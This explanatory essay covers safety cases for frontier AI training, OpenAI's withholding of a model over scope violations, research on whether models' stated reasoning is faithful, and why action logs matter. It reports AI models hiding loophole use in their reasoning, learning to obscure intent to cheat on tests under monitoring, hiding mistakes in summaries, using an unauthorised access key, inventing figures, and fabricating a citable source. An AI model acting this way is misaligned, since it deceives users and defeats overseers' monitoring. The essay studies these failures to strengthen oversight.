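In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for the training stage of its own work. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new kinds of complexity emerge as models become more capable.

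According to 杨's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026), several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. The managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

Individual vetoes make it easier to stop a bad run. If three reviewers each have a 70% chance of spotting a serious flaw and judge independently, at least one will spot it 97% of the time, but a majority will spot it only 78% of the time. But reviewers who read the same document and work for the same company aren't independent.

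The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not deployment. They therefore don't require a safety case for what an agent does to a customer's files. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and from there to public release.

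Other researchers worry about whether safety cases will mean much. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls for AI safety cases to be rethought from their foundations, drawing on established safety assurance. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that a polished safety case once showed that its writers understood the system. Now that writers work under more time pressure and can have AI generate coherent-sounding documents, it argues, they may produce a good safety case without anyone understanding the system.

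Barrett and colleagues suggest that the person making the decision should write a short case that they understand the system. They would have to show they can explain the system, reason about it, predict its behaviour, challenge the argument and revise their view. They would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. The researchers designed tests of these abilities but had not yet tried them on anyone.

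Barrett and colleagues worked through the idea with a fictional robot manufacturer that wants an AI coding agent to write software for machines that work beside people. The agent might pursue hidden aims, so the company would need evidence about both the underlying model and its own checks. They conclude that customers would benefit from a ready-made safety case for the model, but that frontier developers don't currently provide one. The server agent's developer has the same problem with claim C. It can run its own 300 tests, but it relies on another company to know what has changed inside the model.

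### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned shows how little a company may say about a major safety choice. Press reports linked the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI wrote in its November post that it holds back models like this one "when we need more time to meet our safety standards".

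The reason is credible, and OpenAI gave up a release to act on it. But it identifies neither the standard nor the result that fell short. A reviewer would need to know:

- which requirement the model failed, and what result would have passed
- how often it exceeded its scope, in how many test runs, and how serious the consequences would have been outside the test
- how GPT-6 Astra, which customers were already using, performed on the same tests
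- whether the model reported what it had done or tried to conceal it
- whether OpenAI considered a more limited release, for example without tools
- whether its own staff can still use the model
- what evidence would allow a release later

The number of runs matters because a percentage is less certain when it comes from fewer runs. Suppose the model exceeded its scope in 4% of runs. If that means 2 runs out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 14%. If it means 200 out of 5,000, the range is roughly 3.5% to 4.6%. A reviewer would treat the first result as a reason to run more tests and the second as a well-established weakness.

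The comparison with GPT-6 Astra has the most immediate consequences for the public. OpenAI reported a rate of 0% for that model in a test of staying within scope. If GPT-6.1 Astra failed the same test, something went wrong in the newer model. If it failed a new, harder test, GPT-6 Astra might fail it too, and its users would want to know.

Arguably, a company owes less explanation for withholding a model than for releasing it, since the public isn't exposed to a model it can't use. The laws are roughly consistent with this view. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a company deploys a new model, and the EU code requires a full risk assessment at least before one goes on the market. Also, if withholding a model attracted more scrutiny than releasing it, companies would have an incentive to release.

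Still, OpenAI may want to release the model or a successor later. Without a record of what failed, nobody outside the company could tell whether it had fixed the problem or relaxed the standard. OpenAI could give the details to an independent auditor now and publish a summary when it next decides whether to release. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* quotes Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment research, as saying that decisions about AI development need evidence that people outside the companies can examine.

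### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

An agent can also generate explanations of its own actions. Many models write out their reasoning (a "chain of thought") before they act, then summarise their work for the user. It would be convenient if developers could use these texts to explain each side effect.

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far such reasoning can be trusted in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions, then asked again with a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. The researchers then checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

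The researchers also trained models on tasks with a built-in loophole that earned reward for wrong answers. The models learned to use the loophole in over 99% of cases, but in five of the six kinds of task, they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

These results show that a model can leave out the real reason for what it did. The problem may be smaller for agents than the results suggest, because a model can follow a hint without much thought, but a job with many steps is hard to do without writing down some of the plan.

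In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one AI model to monitor another for two ways of cheating on tests in coding tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's written reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the monitored model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and continued to cheat.

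How a developer trains an agent affects whether the developer can later rely on the reasons it gives. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's September guidelines tell developers not to let automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to evade monitoring.

The evidence from 2026 includes several failures that OpenAI found in its own models, described in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. During training of the GPT-5.6 series, some copies of the model inserted instructions into their summaries to hide mistakes or misbehaviour from the user. Another model used an exposed access key without permission while looking for earnings figures for a California county. When it couldn't find the figures, it invented some and presented them as coming from the requested source.

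In a third case, a user asked an unreleased model to list large lakes. The model worked out the correct answer with a program, but it also needed a web page to cite, so it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that, without the user's knowledge. Someone who read only the answer would have seen a correct list with a source, and would not have known that the model had created the source as a side effect.

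These incidents show that a model can give a false or incomplete account when it takes an action a user would want to know about. OpenAI selected them because they were unexpected or concerning, so they can't be used to estimate how often models mislead people.

The problem may grow, since OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). In November 2026 the company proposed industry-wide limits on AI capabilities. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

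### Why action logs are needed as well

An action log is a record that the surrounding software makes of each command an agent gives and what happened as a result. The agent doesn't write the log, so a mistaken or misleading summary doesn't change it. Suppose the server agent reports: "I archived 12 old files and checked every copy." The log might compare with that report as follows:

| The agent's summary | The log |
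|---|---|
| Archived 12 files | 11 files moved to the archive and 1 deleted |
| Checked every copy | 8 copies checked |
| Changed nothing else | Archive folder opened to the whole company |

The summary sounds careful, and the agent may have reasoned sincerely from a wrong count. Either way, the developer can find the deleted file's owner and close the folder without first working out what the agent intended.

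A log for judging side effects should record what the agent changed, the state before the change, the permission it used and the instruction it was carrying out. The developer has to collect this information from the start. The EU code warns that relevant information about a serious incident may have been lost or overwritten by the time a company notices something is wrong.

The agent must also be unable to edit its log. OpenAI's guidelines recommend keeping transcripts in write-once storage, which also protects them from accidental changes by staff.

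OpenAI mostly uses software to read the logs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system that looks for warning signs in a model's internal activity as it generates each token. The system passes possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a likely breach of a critical security boundary is a false alarm.

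This monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If a developer spends $50,000 a month on running its agent, similar monitoring would add about $10,000 a month. That may be worthwhile for an agent that can delete customers' records, but it would be hard to justify for one that only suggests file names.

A log shows what an agent did but often not why. If the agent deleted a folder of old results, the log doesn't show whether it misread the request or thought the folder was temporary. The agent's stated reasoning may suggest an answer, which the developer can test as the Anthropic researchers tested hints, by changing one thing and running the job again. Suppose the agent wrote that it deleted the folder because the results were out of date. The developer restores the folder on a test server and runs the job 100 times with its original name, "temp_results",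 and 100 times with the name "results". If the agent deletes it 90 times under the first name and 5 times under the second, the name mattered far more than the agent's explanation suggested, and the developer knows what to fix.
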